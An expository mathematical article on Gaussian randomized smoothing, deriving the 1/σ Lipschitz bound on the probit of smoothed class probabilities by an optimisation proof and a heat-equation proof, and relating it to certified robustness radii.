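# The Lipschitz interpretation of Gaussian-smoothed classifiers

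## Smoothed classifiers and certificates from a Lipschitz bound

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. To classify an input x, it adds Gaussian noise to x many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Averaging over the noise makes the class probabilities change gradually as x moves, however erratic the original classifier is. The Lipschitz interpretation bounds how fast they change. If the probability of a class under the noise is passed through the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the result changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This bound can be used to calculate a distance from x within which the prediction cannot change.

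The method is a response to adversarial perturbations, which are deliberately chosen changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier return a wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), shows an ordinary image network whose lead for the correct class falls from 10.2 to zero as the input moves a distance of about 0.07 from one photograph. Distance here and below means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

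Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that many early defences were heuristics and that most of them failed against stronger attacks. A certified radius is meant to prevent such failures. It is a distance r around an input such that the prediction provably stays the same under every perturbation shorter than r. Cohen and colleagues note that on a full-sized photograph, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels, the full range, in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels.

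A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if the classifier is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

Certifying the original network directly is hard. For the common networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), deciding exactly whether a given radius is safe is NP-complete. Faster methods that only bound the safe radius tend to give very small values on large networks. Smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the network with a classifier that is easier to analyze.

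### Averaging over noise

Call the original function f the base classifier. For each class y it gives a score f_y(x) between 0 and 1. If the classifier outputs only a label, the score is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. Nothing else about f matters: it may jump, oscillate or have no gradient anywhere (strictly it has to be measurable, so that averages exist). The smoothed probability of class y is the average score under noise,

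p_y(x) = E[f_y(x + δ)], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where N(0, σ²I) is the Gaussian distribution that adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest p_y(x). In mathematics this kind of averaging has an older name, the Weierstrass transform of f.

Averaging over noise turns a jump in the base classifier's score into a gradual change, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the base classifier returns class A when x lies between 0 and 1 and class B everywhere else, and let σ = 0.5. At x = 0.5, the noisy input stays between 0 and 1 whenever the noise is smaller than one standard deviation, so p_A = 0.683. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the base score for A drops from 1 to 0, while the smoothed probability only falls from 0.484 to 0.470. At x = 0.99 the smoothed classifier already returns B, although the base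 classifier returns A. Because the two classifiers can disagree, anything proved about the smoothed classifier does not carry over to the base classifier.

For a neural network, p_y(x) can't be computed exactly because it is an integral over as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. In practice, we sample the noise, count the labels, and use a lower confidence limit for the leading class. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. The theory below treats the probabilities as known, but it still applies when confidence limits replace them, because a lower limit on p_A and an upper limit on the others can only shrink the radius.

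### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function h is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of h. It bounds how fast h can change and, if h is differentiable, the length of its gradient. Along the straight line from x to x′, the rate of change at each point is at most the length of the gradient, so if the gradient is never longer than L, the total change is at most L times the distance from x to x′. Conversely, if the gradient is longer than L at some point, a short enough step along it violates the inequality.

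In the example, the base score for A jumps from 1 to 0 at a single point, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The same is true of any classifier that outputs labels and uses more than one of them. People call a classifier Lipschitz when its scores are Lipschitz. The smoothed probability is differentiable even where f is not, and its slope at x = 1 is about −0.69.

Given such a cap, the following lemma shows how far the input can move before another class overtakes the leading one. It also applies if the probabilities are first put on a different scale. The lemma appears in Jerry Li's course notes on certified defences, *Lecture 14* (2019).

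Let m be an increasing function, and suppose that m(p_y(x)) is L-Lipschitz in x for every class y. At a given x, let A be the class with the largest smoothed probability and B the runner-up, with probabilities p_A and p_B. Then A remains the top class at every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ < (m(p_A) − m(p_B)) / (2L).

Let M be the midpoint between m(p_A) and m(p_B). Within the stated distance, each transformed probability changes by less than half the gap between m(p_A) and m(p_B).

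1. The value for A starts at m(p_A) and falls by less than half the gap, so it is still above M.
2. The value for any other class starts at m(p_B) or lower and rises by less than half the gap, so it is still below M.
3. Since m is increasing, the order of the transformed values is the order of the probabilities, and A still leads.

The factor 2 is there because in the worst case A falls and a rival rises at the same time, both at full speed.

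The lemma does not depend on noise or neural networks, so everything specific to smoothing must enter through m and L. Rescaling m leaves the radius unchanged, since doubling m also doubles L, but the shape of m matters. A good choice of m stretches the parts of the scale from 0 to 1 where the smoothed probability can only change slowly, because m can be steep there without increasing L.

The simplest choice is m(p) = p. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, show that with noise of standard deviation 1, every smoothed probability is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. For general σ the constant is √(2/π)/σ, and the lemma then gives a radius of σ√(π/8)·(p_A − p_B). Because p_A − p_B never exceeds 1, this radius is at most about 0.63σ, however confident the smoothed classifier is.

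The other choice is m = Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function: Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. We call Φ⁻¹(p) the probit value of p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.33 at p = 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Salman and colleagues prove that the probit value of a smoothed probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any f, and the next section gives their proof. With two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A, the choices compare as follows.

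| p_A | m(p) = p, L = √(2/π)/σ | m(p) = p, L = 1/(σ√(2π)) | m = Φ⁻¹, L = 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13σ | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.8 | 0.38σ | 0.75σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.99 | 0.61σ | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.9999 | 0.63σ | 1.25σ | 3.72σ |

The middle column uses a constant half as large, which is also valid for functions with values between 0 and 1. Salman and colleagues write that the plain bound and the probit bound give the same guarantee when the gap between p_A and p_B is small. This is correct only with the smaller constant, and only when both probabilities are close to one half. With the constant in their own lemma, the plain radius is only half the probit radius even then. For confident predictions, which users would most like to certify, the choice of m matters far more than a factor of 2 in L.

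### The radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter

Putting m = Φ⁻¹ and L = 1/σ into the lemma gives

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues published this radius in 2019. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2, the probit values are 0.52 and −0.84, and R is 0.34. Their procedure uses 1 − p_A as an upper limit for p_B instead of estimating p_B separately, which makes the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and would lower the radius here to 0.26. In the one-dimensional example, the certificate at x = 0.5 is safe but rather cautious, since R is 0.24 and the smoothed classifier keeps returning A out to a distance of about 0.47.

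Two earlier papers proved radii for the same construction. Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomized computation can reveal about its input, and Li and colleagues used tools from information theory. Both radii were smaller than necessary. The 2019 radius R is tight in that, for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a smoothed prediction that changes. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than p_A and p_B.

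Cohen and colleagues derived their certificate from a worst-case question rather than a Lipschitz constant. Among all base classifiers that give class A smoothed probability p_A at x, which one minimizes the smoothed probability of A at x + v, for a fixed perturbation v?

Statisticians had met this problem before, in hypothesis testing. Someone has a single sample and wants to decide whether it came from a Gaussian centred at x or from one centred at x + v, with a fixed limit on how often the test may wrongly reject the first. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, the best test compares the likelihood of the sample under the two distributions and sets a threshold on the ratio. For two Gaussians with the same spread, that ratio depends only on how far the sample lies in the direction of v, so the threshold is a flat cut through space at right angles to v. The worst base classifier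 is therefore a half-space classifier, which outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. It gives a floor for A:

p_A(x + v) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) − ‖v‖/σ).

The same argument gives an upper bound for class B, with a plus sign in place of the minus. Class A is guaranteed to stay ahead of B when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound, which is the case exactly when ‖v‖ < R.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the floor gives the Lipschitz bound, under which the probit value of A falls by at most ‖v‖/σ. Since the inequality holds for every x and every v, swapping the two points gives the same limit on how much it rises. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) derived the bound this way in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They were studying saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it influences a prediction, and wanted to guarantee that one pixel's smoothed score would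 stay above another's. Because these scores are real numbers rather than labels, they treated each score as the probability of a coin flip and applied the lemma that Cohen and colleagues had proved for 0-or-1 outputs.

The proof by Salman and colleagues does not use the earlier lemma. It bounds the gradient of the smoothed probability at a single point, then derives the radius. Of the two Lipschitz papers of 2019, only this one avoids the lemma, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the radius. Cohen and colleagues later added a footnote crediting both papers with a more general result, from which the theorem of Cohen and colleagues follows by treating each class separately.

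The probit value is finite only when the smoothed probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which reuses the bound for networks that output features instead of classes, states this condition in its lemma. The condition does not limit the certificate for smoothed classifiers. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so if p_A(x) = 1 at even one input, the base classifier returns A almost everywhere and the smoothed prediction never changes.

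The 1/σ bound has two proofs, one by optimisation and one from the heat equation, and several other kinds of evidence help show how useful it is. Some classifiers are simple enough to compute exactly, so their certified radius can be compared with the true one. The same inequality leads to theorems for other kinds of noise and for outputs that are not classes. Experiments on trained networks compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, and researchers have studied how much the radius grows when one knows more about the classifier than p_A and p_B. Smoothed classifiers can also be compared with Lipschitz networks, which apply the margin lemma to their own scores without adding noise.

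## The proof by optimisation: bounding the gradient of a smoothed probability

One way to prove the Lipschitz bound is to write down the gradient of the smoothed probability and find its largest possible norm. Salman and colleagues do this in an appendix, which they offer as a more concise alternative to the proof by Cohen and colleagues. They fix the value of the smoothed probability at one input and show that, among all base classifiers that give this value, a half-space classifier makes the probability change fastest there. The proof handles one class at a time, so f below is the base score of that class and p is its smoothed probability.

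### The gradient as an average over noise

A base classifier that outputs labels is flat except where it jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and averaging that gradient over the noise would give zero even where p is steep. The way around this is to put the dependence on x into the noise density. Write p as an integral over the noisy input t = x + δ:

p(x) = ∫ f(t) g(t − x) dt,

where g is the density of N(0, σ²I). Moving x leaves the score f(t) unchanged at every point t and only shifts the weights. The weights are smooth, and their gradient with respect to x is g(t − x)·(t − x)/σ². Putting this into the integral gives

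∇p(x) = E[δ f(x + δ)] / σ².

This is Stein's formula, named after the statistician Charles Stein. Differentiating inside the integral is valid because f never exceeds 1 and the gradient of a Gaussian density decays fast enough to have a finite integral. *Lecture 14* omits this step as standard analysis. In their appendix, Salman and colleagues print x − t where the formula needs t − x, but this sign error doesn't affect their bound because they bound the gradient in every direction.

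If f outputs labels, E[δ f(x + δ)] is p(x) times the average noise vector among the noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the class, so the gradient points from x towards the centre of those copies. The gradient is zero if the copies surround x evenly, and longest when they fill exactly the half of space on one side of x. If they all lie far to one side, the gradient is short because p(x) is tiny.

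In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the base classifier returns A between 0 and 1, and σ = 0.5. At x = 1 the noisy copy falls in that interval with probability 0.477, and when it does, the noise averages −0.361. Stein's formula gives 0.477 × (−0.361) / 0.25 = −0.69, which is the slope quoted earlier.

Because the formula needs only the outputs of f, one can also estimate the gradient by sampling noise, running the classifier and averaging δf/σ². Salman and colleagues tried this as an attack on smoothed classifiers and found it quite weak. They suspected that the estimate varies too much from sample to sample, and a calculation supports this. For a 32 by 32 colour image and σ = 0.5, δ/σ² has length about 111, whereas the bound below implies that the true gradient is never longer than 0.8. Averaging 128 samples still leaves a random error of up to about 10. This error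 does not affect the proof, which uses the exact average.

### The steepest base classifier

The length of the gradient is its largest component in any direction, so fix a unit vector u and consider the slope u·∇p(x). It helps to measure the noise in units of σ. Let Z = δ/σ, which is a standard Gaussian vector, and let q(z) = f(x + σz) be the base score as a function of the rescaled noise. Stein's formula becomes

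u·∇p(x) = E[(u·Z) q(Z)] / σ.

Whatever the base classifier was, q has values between 0 and 1 and its average E[q(Z)] is p(x). This gives an optimisation problem that no longer mentions the classifier:

maximize E[(u·Z) q(Z)] over all functions q with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1 and E[q(Z)] = p.

Think of p as a budget of probability mass to distribute over the possible noise vectors. Mass at z contributes u·z for each unit, and since q cannot exceed 1, each region can hold no more than its Gaussian probability. The best plan is to fill the regions with the largest u·z first and stop when the budget runs out. This gives the half-space function

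h(z) = 1 if u·z ≥ c, and 0 otherwise, with c = −Φ⁻¹(p).

The threshold c must satisfy P(u·Z > c) = p. In any number of dimensions, u·Z is a standard Gaussian variable, so this probability is Φ(−c), which gives c = −Φ⁻¹(p).

To prove that h is the best choice, compare it with any other allowed q. The two functions have the same average, so the mass that q is missing where h is larger equals the mass that q has to spare where h is smaller. But h can be larger than q only where u·z ≥ c, and smaller only where u·z < c. Turning q into h therefore moves mass from places where u·z is below c to places where it is at least c, and the objective cannot fall. In symbols,

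(u·z − c)(h(z) − q(z)) ≥ 0 for every z,

because the two factors never have opposite signs. Taking the average over Z gives

E[(u·Z) h(Z)] − E[(u·Z) q(Z)] ≥ c(p − p) = 0.

Salman and colleagues phrase this exchange argument as a contradiction. They suppose that some function other than h is the maximizer, then move mass as above to obtain a better one. Such an argument usually needs a separate proof that a maximizer exists, because without one it might show only that every candidate can be improved. Here the improved function is h itself, so they compare h directly with each rival and do not need an existence proof.

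In the interval example, at x = 1 with u pointing left into the interval, the base classifier returns A where u·z lies between 0 and 2. The half-space with the same probability, 0.477, contains all points with u·z above 0.057. Moving a probability mass of 0.023 from the strip between 0 and 0.057 to the region beyond 2 turns the interval into the half-space and raises the slope from 0.69 to 0.80.

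What remains is to calculate the value that h achieves. Only the component of the noise along u matters, and sφ(s) is the derivative of −φ(s), so

E[(u·Z) h(Z)] = ∫ sφ(s) ds from c to ∞ = φ(c) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The last step uses the symmetry of φ. The result is the same for every direction u, so it bounds the whole gradient:

‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) / σ.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park et al., 2022) makes this inequality the main statement of the lemma and derives the Lipschitz property from it. The inequality is more informative than a Lipschitz constant for p alone, because the bound depends on the current value of p. The norm of the gradient can reach 0.399/σ when p = 0.5, but only 0.175/σ when p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ when p = 0.99. The bound shrinks as p approaches 1 because the noise averages to zero. If the base classifier returned the class for every noisy copy,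 the noise vectors in Stein's formula would cancel exactly. At p = 0.99, the gradient comes entirely from the one copy in a hundred for which the classifier returns a different class.

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, because once the direction u is fixed, the other directions do not affect the maximum. The bound is therefore the same for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values as for a single number.

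### From the gradient to the certified radius

By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the gradient of p multiplied by the derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p. That derivative is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), because Φ has derivative φ and the slope of an inverse function is the reciprocal of the original slope. The factor φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) cancels, leaving

‖∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖ ≤ 1/σ.

Adding up the changes along the straight line from x to x′ gives the theorem. For every measurable f with values between 0 and 1,

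|Φ⁻¹(p(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ / σ.

In the interval example at x = 1, the probit value has a slope of 1.73 in absolute value, against a limit of 2.

The chain rule breaks down if p is 0 or 1, where the probit value is infinite. As the previous section explained, a smoothed probability that reaches 1 at one input equals 1 everywhere, and the same reasoning applies to 0. So if p is strictly between 0 and 1 at x, the probit value is finite along the whole path from x to any other input.

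An infinite radius is correct when p_A = 1, but sampling can never certify one. Suppose the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an image to class A. With a 0.1% chance of error, the lower confidence limit for p_A is about 0.99993, so the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ.

Salman and colleagues write out the proof for σ = 1. The general case follows by applying the theorem, with noise of standard deviation 1, to f̃(z) = f(σz). The smoothed probability of f at x equals that of f̃ at x/σ, and since distances are divided by σ, the Lipschitz constant is 1/σ. *Lecture 14* rescales in the wrong direction and prints "σ-Lipschitz" where it should have 1/σ. A quick way to catch the error is to remember that more noise should make a smoothed probability change more slowly. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust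 Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) copies the mistake into a radius with σ in the denominator. Its experiments measure accuracy and resistance to attacks, so the wrong radius does not affect those results.

The margin lemma turns the 1/σ bound into the certified radius R of the previous section. Brau and colleagues' margin theorem for L2 distance, which divides the lead by √2·L, does not improve the factor of 2 in the formula for R. Their L limits the change in the whole vector of class scores, while 1/σ limits each probit value separately. Two probit values can change at the full rate in opposite directions, in which case the vector changes at a rate of √2/σ. Multiplying this by the theorem's √2 gives 2/σ again.

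*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the lemma in the form that σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz. With only two classes, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for the leading class is also the certified radius, so moving the input by a distance d can reduce the radius by at most d. The same move can also reduce the true distance to the decision boundary by at most d. Brau and colleagues point out that the true distance changes at a rate of exactly 1 almost everywhere, and that a 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary underestimates it wherever the score grows more slowly. The certified radius therefore underestimates the true distance to the extent that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes more slowly than 1/σ between the input and the boundary.

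### Why the probit scale is the right one

Up to this point Φ⁻¹ may look like a lucky guess that happened to cancel a factor. In fact the gradient bound determines it. Take any increasing, differentiable scale m. The chain rule gives

‖∇m(p(x))‖ ≤ m′(p(x))·φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) / σ,

and for each value of p a half-space classifier reaches this limit. A Lipschitz constant L that is valid for all base classifiers must therefore be at least as large as the right-hand side at every p. If the right-hand side is larger at some values of p than at others, the worst value sets L, and the lemma is too pessimistic at the rest.

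The bound loses no tightness if the right-hand side is constant, which requires m′(p) to be proportional to 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), the derivative of Φ⁻¹. The only solutions are m(p) = aΦ⁻¹(p) + b with a > 0, and a and b do not affect the radius.

It also follows that no other scale can give a larger radius for any pair p_A and p_B. Since L is at least m′(p)φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, the slope m′(p) is at most σL times the slope of Φ⁻¹. Adding up the slopes from p_B to p_A gives

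m(p_A) − m(p_B) ≤ σL·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Dividing by 2L leaves the radius from the lemma on the left and R on the right.

Classifiers often produce their probabilities from scores on the log-odds scale, m(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), but the lemma gives no radius on this scale because it stretches the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 too much. With a half-space classifier, the log-odds change at a rate of 1.60/σ at p = 0.5, 2.69/σ at p = 0.99 and 3.96/σ at p = 0.9999. The rate grows without bound as p approaches 1, so no finite L works for every base classifier.

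### The bound on the raw probability

Leaving the probability on its original scale has the opposite problem. With m(p) = p, the slope limit is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, which is largest at p = 0.5. The sharp Lipschitz constant of a smoothed probability is therefore

φ(0)/σ = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/σ.

Salman and colleagues' constant of √(2/π)/σ is twice as large. They obtain it by replacing f with its maximum of 1 in Stein's formula and u·δ with its absolute value. To attain this bound, f would have to be 1 where u·δ is positive and −1 where u·δ is negative. The constant is therefore tight for functions between −1 and 1, but a class score cannot go below 0.

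Subtracting 1/2 from f recovers the missing factor. The noise averages to zero, so the subtraction does not change the gradient. The shifted function lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the same crude estimate now gives half the constant. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the sharp value for σ = 1 differently. It rotates the coordinates so that u is the first axis, integrates out the other axes, and sets f to 1 where the remaining coordinate is positive and to 0 elsewhere.

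The same paper nevertheless uses the larger constant to certify a diffusion classifier, which chooses the class label that best helps a denoising network reconstruct the image. Part of the paper's Lipschitz bound comes from smoothing the squared reconstruction error, which lies between 0 and 1 after division by the number of pixel values. The smaller constant applies to this part too. For 32-by-32-pixel colour images, using it would reduce the factor containing the constant from 0.83 to 0.44 and nearly double the radii computed from the bound for the same classifier.

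For ordinary smoothing, even the sharp constant certifies a much smaller radius than is possible when the prediction is confident. The table is for two classes and σ = 0.5.

| p_A | Steepest possible slope of p_A at this value | Radius from the probit value | Radius from the raw probability, sharp constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 1.163 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.627 |

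Each radius is a lower bound on how far the input must move before p_A can fall to one half. The raw bound assumes that p_A falls by 0.798 per unit of distance all the way, which is the maximum rate for σ = 0.5. The probit bound uses the maximum rate at each value of p_A along the way. At p_A = 0.99 that rate is 15 times lower, so the first part of the fall requires a much larger distance than the raw bound allows for. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.52 to the probit radius and only 0.11 to the raw radius.

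When p_A and p_B are both close to one half, the largest possible gradient hardly varies, so the two methods give nearly the same radius. A small gap between p_A and p_B does not ensure this if both are far from one half. On a task with many classes, for example, the leading class might have p_A = 0.10 and the runner-up p_B = 0.08. The probit radius is then 0.062σ, and the sharp raw radius is 0.025σ.

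### More than two classes

With three or more classes, knowing the runner-up's probability can matter more than using the better scale. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2, R is 0.683σ, but it falls to 0.524σ if one knows only that p_B is at most 0.3. The sharp raw bound with p_B = 0.2 gives 0.627σ, which is larger than 0.524σ even though the raw scale is less suitable.

The difference arises because A can drop below one half and still be ahead when B is known to start at 0.2. If B might hold all the remaining probability, the certificate has to stop as soon as A could drop to one half. When B starts at 0.2, the worst case at a distance of 0.683σ is a tie, with A and B both at 0.437 and the third class at 0.126. A base classifier with two parallel boundaries produces exactly this tie, with A on one side, B on the other and the third class in the strip between them.

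### The relation to the Neyman–Pearson lemma

Salman and colleagues reach the same inequality as Cohen and colleagues without citing the Neyman–Pearson lemma in their proof. Integrating the gradient bound along a perturbation v gives p(x + v) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖v‖/σ), which Cohen and colleagues obtained in one step. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves a bound of this form for average scores, then proves it again starting from the lemma of Salman and colleagues.

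The two arguments are closely related. To apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a shift of length s in direction u, one ranks the points t by how much more likely they are under the Gaussian centred at x + su than under the one centred at x. The likelihood ratio is

exp(s u·(t − x)/σ² − s²/(2σ²)).

For very small s, this likelihood ratio is about 1 + s u·(t − x)/σ². The coefficient of s is the weight that multiplies f in Stein's formula, so choosing f to maximize the gradient is the same as choosing the best test between two Gaussians an infinitesimal distance apart. Like the exchange argument, the usual proof of the Neyman–Pearson lemma moves mass from low-ranked points to high-ranked ones. "Without Neyman–Pearson" therefore means that the proof does not assume the lemma. It still uses the lemma's main idea, in a special case simple enough to prove in a few lines.

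With Gaussian noise, many small worst cases add up to the exact worst case for a large shift because the same half-space classifier is worst at every step. In general they might not, since the worst base classifier could differ from one step to the next, and no single classifier could then be worst throughout. To see why the Gaussian case works, suppose x moves perpendicularly towards the boundary of the half-space, so that the smoothed probability falls to p. Among base classifiers with smoothed probability p at the new input, the one that would make it fall fastest is again a half-space. The threshold formula puts its boundary at a distance of σ|Φ⁻¹(p)| from the new input, which is where the old boundary already is.

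For a fixed perturbation, the two proofs give the same certificate. The Neyman–Pearson argument needs no derivatives and extends more directly to noise distributions without a smooth density. The gradient argument bounds the gradient at each input, and this bound can be compared with the actual gradient there. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this comparison. If the gradient at x has norm less than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, the base classifier cannot be the worst-case half-space for that p, and a larger radius may be provable.

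## The proof from the heat equation

The optimisation proof keeps σ fixed and treats one input at a time. Another proof starts with no noise and raises σ gradually, tracking the smoothed probability at all inputs together. As σ grows, this probability obeys the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a solid. This proof is longer, but it gives a better constant when the base scores are already smooth, and it connects the inequality to older work in analysis where it also appears. The heat equation also explains why smoothing moves the boundaries between classes.

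### The Weierstrass transform as heat flow

Let t = σ² be the variance of the noise, and define

u(x, t) = E[f(x + √t Z)], with Z a standard Gaussian vector.

The function u(x, t) equals the base score f(x) at t = 0 and the smoothed probability p(x) at t = σ². For each positive t, u(·, t) is a Weierstrass transform of f.

Raising the variance from t to t + h is the same as adding a further, independent noise vector of variance h. So u(x, t + h) is the average of u(·, t) over that extra noise:

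u(x, t + h) = E[u(x + √h Z, t)].

Now expand the right-hand side in powers of √h. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. In the second-order term, the mixed derivatives drop out because the coordinates of Z are uncorrelated, and each pure second derivative contributes half of itself times h. Dividing by h and letting h shrink gives

u_t = ½Δu,

where u_t is the derivative with respect to t, and the Laplacian Δu is the sum of the second derivatives in all coordinates. The base classifier is the initial temperature, equal to 1 inside the region of the class and 0 outside. As t increases, the probability falls wherever it is higher than the average over its immediate surroundings, and rises wherever it is lower.

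Many texts write the heat equation as u_t = Δu. In that convention σ² = 2t instead of σ² = t, so a bound of 1/t in the notation above becomes 1/(2t). Mixing the two conventions makes the Lipschitz constant wrong by a factor of √2.

Since the variances of independent noise add, smoothing with σ₁ and then with σ₂ is the same as smoothing once with standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Two rounds at σ = 0.25 equal one round at 0.354, which lowers the Lipschitz constant of the probit value from 4 to 2.83. This rule holds only if the second round smooths the first round's probabilities. If it smooths the labels instead, the boundaries between classes move differently.

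The heat equation acts on each frequency separately. A wave such as cos(ξ·x) keeps its shape, but its amplitude is multiplied by exp(−σ²|ξ|²/2). A wave keeps 82% of its amplitude if its wavelength is 10σ, 0.7% if it is 2σ, and only about 3 parts in a billion if it is σ. If a base classifier flips between classes on a scale much finer than σ, those flips therefore leave almost no trace in the smoothed probability.

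The loss of high frequencies also makes u real-analytic in x, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. A smoothed probability that is constant on a small ball must therefore be constant everywhere, so smoothing cannot produce some functions that Lipschitz networks can represent.

### An equation for the probit value

Let v = Φ⁻¹(u) be the probit value, so that u = Φ(v). Differentiating this relation, and using φ′(s) = −sφ(s), gives

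u_t = φ(v)v_t and Δu = φ(v)(Δv − v|∇v|²).

Put both into the heat equation and φ(v) cancels:

v_t = ½Δv − ½v|∇v|².

The first term on the right spreads v out like heat. The second pulls v towards zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half, and it pulls harder where v is steeper.

The aim is to bound the squared slope w = |∇v|² by 1/t. To find how w changes with t, differentiate it and substitute the equation for v:

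w_t = 2∇v·∇v_t = ∇v·∇Δv − ∇v·∇(vw).

By the product rule, ∇v·∇(vw) = w² + v∇v·∇w. The remaining term, ∇v·∇Δv, comes from taking the Laplacian of w directly:

½Δw = ∇v·∇Δv + |D²v|²,

where D²v is the matrix of second derivatives of v and |D²v|² is the sum of its squared entries. Together these give

w_t = ½Δw − v∇v·∇w − |D²v|² − w².

Consider the point where w is largest at a given t. The gradient of w is zero there, and Δw cannot be positive. The term −|D²v|² cannot be positive either. What is left is w_t ≤ −w², so the largest value M(t) of the squared slope satisfies

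M′ ≤ −M².

Dividing by −M² turns this into (1/M)′ ≥ 1. The reciprocal of M grows at a rate of at least 1, and it starts at zero or above, so 1/M(t) ≥ t. Hence w ≤ 1/t, and with t = σ²,

|∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ 1/σ.

The function 1/t solves W′ = −W² with an infinite starting value, which is the right comparison for a base classifier that jumps between labels.

With a finite starting value the same comparison proves more. Suppose Φ⁻¹(f) is already L-Lipschitz before any smoothing. Then 1/M starts at 1/L² or above, and the probit value of the smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant at most

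1/√(σ² + 1/L²).

For L = 2 and σ = 0.5 this bound is 1.41 instead of 2, so the certified radius for the same p_A and p_B is 41% larger. Using the bound requires knowing L for the base network, which is hard to find for an ordinary network, and smoothing was meant to avoid having to find it. The optimisation proof gives no such result because it allows every f with the given average, including discontinuous ones.

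### What the maximum principle needs

The argument above assumed that w reaches a maximum, which it may not do on all of space. In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, where the base classifier returns A between 0 and 1, the absolute slope of the probit value is 1.73 at x = 1, 1.974 at x = 1.5 and 1.997 at x = 2. The slope approaches 2 as x moves away from this interval but never reaches it. The coefficient v in the equation for w also grows without bound.

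The remedy is to start with a base score that stays away from 0 and 1. For a small ε > 0, replace f by

f_ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)f.

Its smoothed probability u_ε lies between ε and 1 − ε, so v is bounded and φ(v) is bounded away from zero. Stein's formula also gives a crude bound on the gradient of u_ε, so w is bounded from any positive time t₀ onwards. The size of that bound does not matter. The only fact used from the optimisation proof is that the gradient is finite.

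Next, compare w with W = 1/(t − t₀), which is infinite at t₀ and so starts above w. Suppose w − W became positive somewhere. It might do so without reaching a maximum, by creeping upwards as x goes to infinity. To prevent this, subtract a small penalty

η(√(1 + |x|²) + Ct), with η > 0.

The penalty grows with |x|, so the difference w − W minus the penalty reaches its maximum at some finite point. If the maximum were positive, the equation for w would imply that C is at most half the number of dimensions plus the largest value of |v∇v|. Choosing a larger C gives a contradiction. Letting η go to 0 proves w ≤ W, and letting t₀ go to 0 proves w ≤ 1/t.

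It remains to remove ε. Written in terms of the probability, the result is

|∇u_ε| ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(u_ε))/√t, with u_ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)u.

As ε goes to 0, both sides converge to the same expressions with u in place of u_ε, which gives the bound for the original f.

### When the bound is an equality

The proof discards the term |D²v|², so equality requires that term to be zero. Suppose w equals 1/t at a single input and a single positive noise level. The strong maximum principle states that a solution cannot touch its upper limit at one point without having been equal to it everywhere at all earlier times. So w = 1/t at every input for all smaller t, the equation for w forces D²v = 0, and v is linear in x:

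v(x, t) = (a·x − c)/√t, with |a| = 1.

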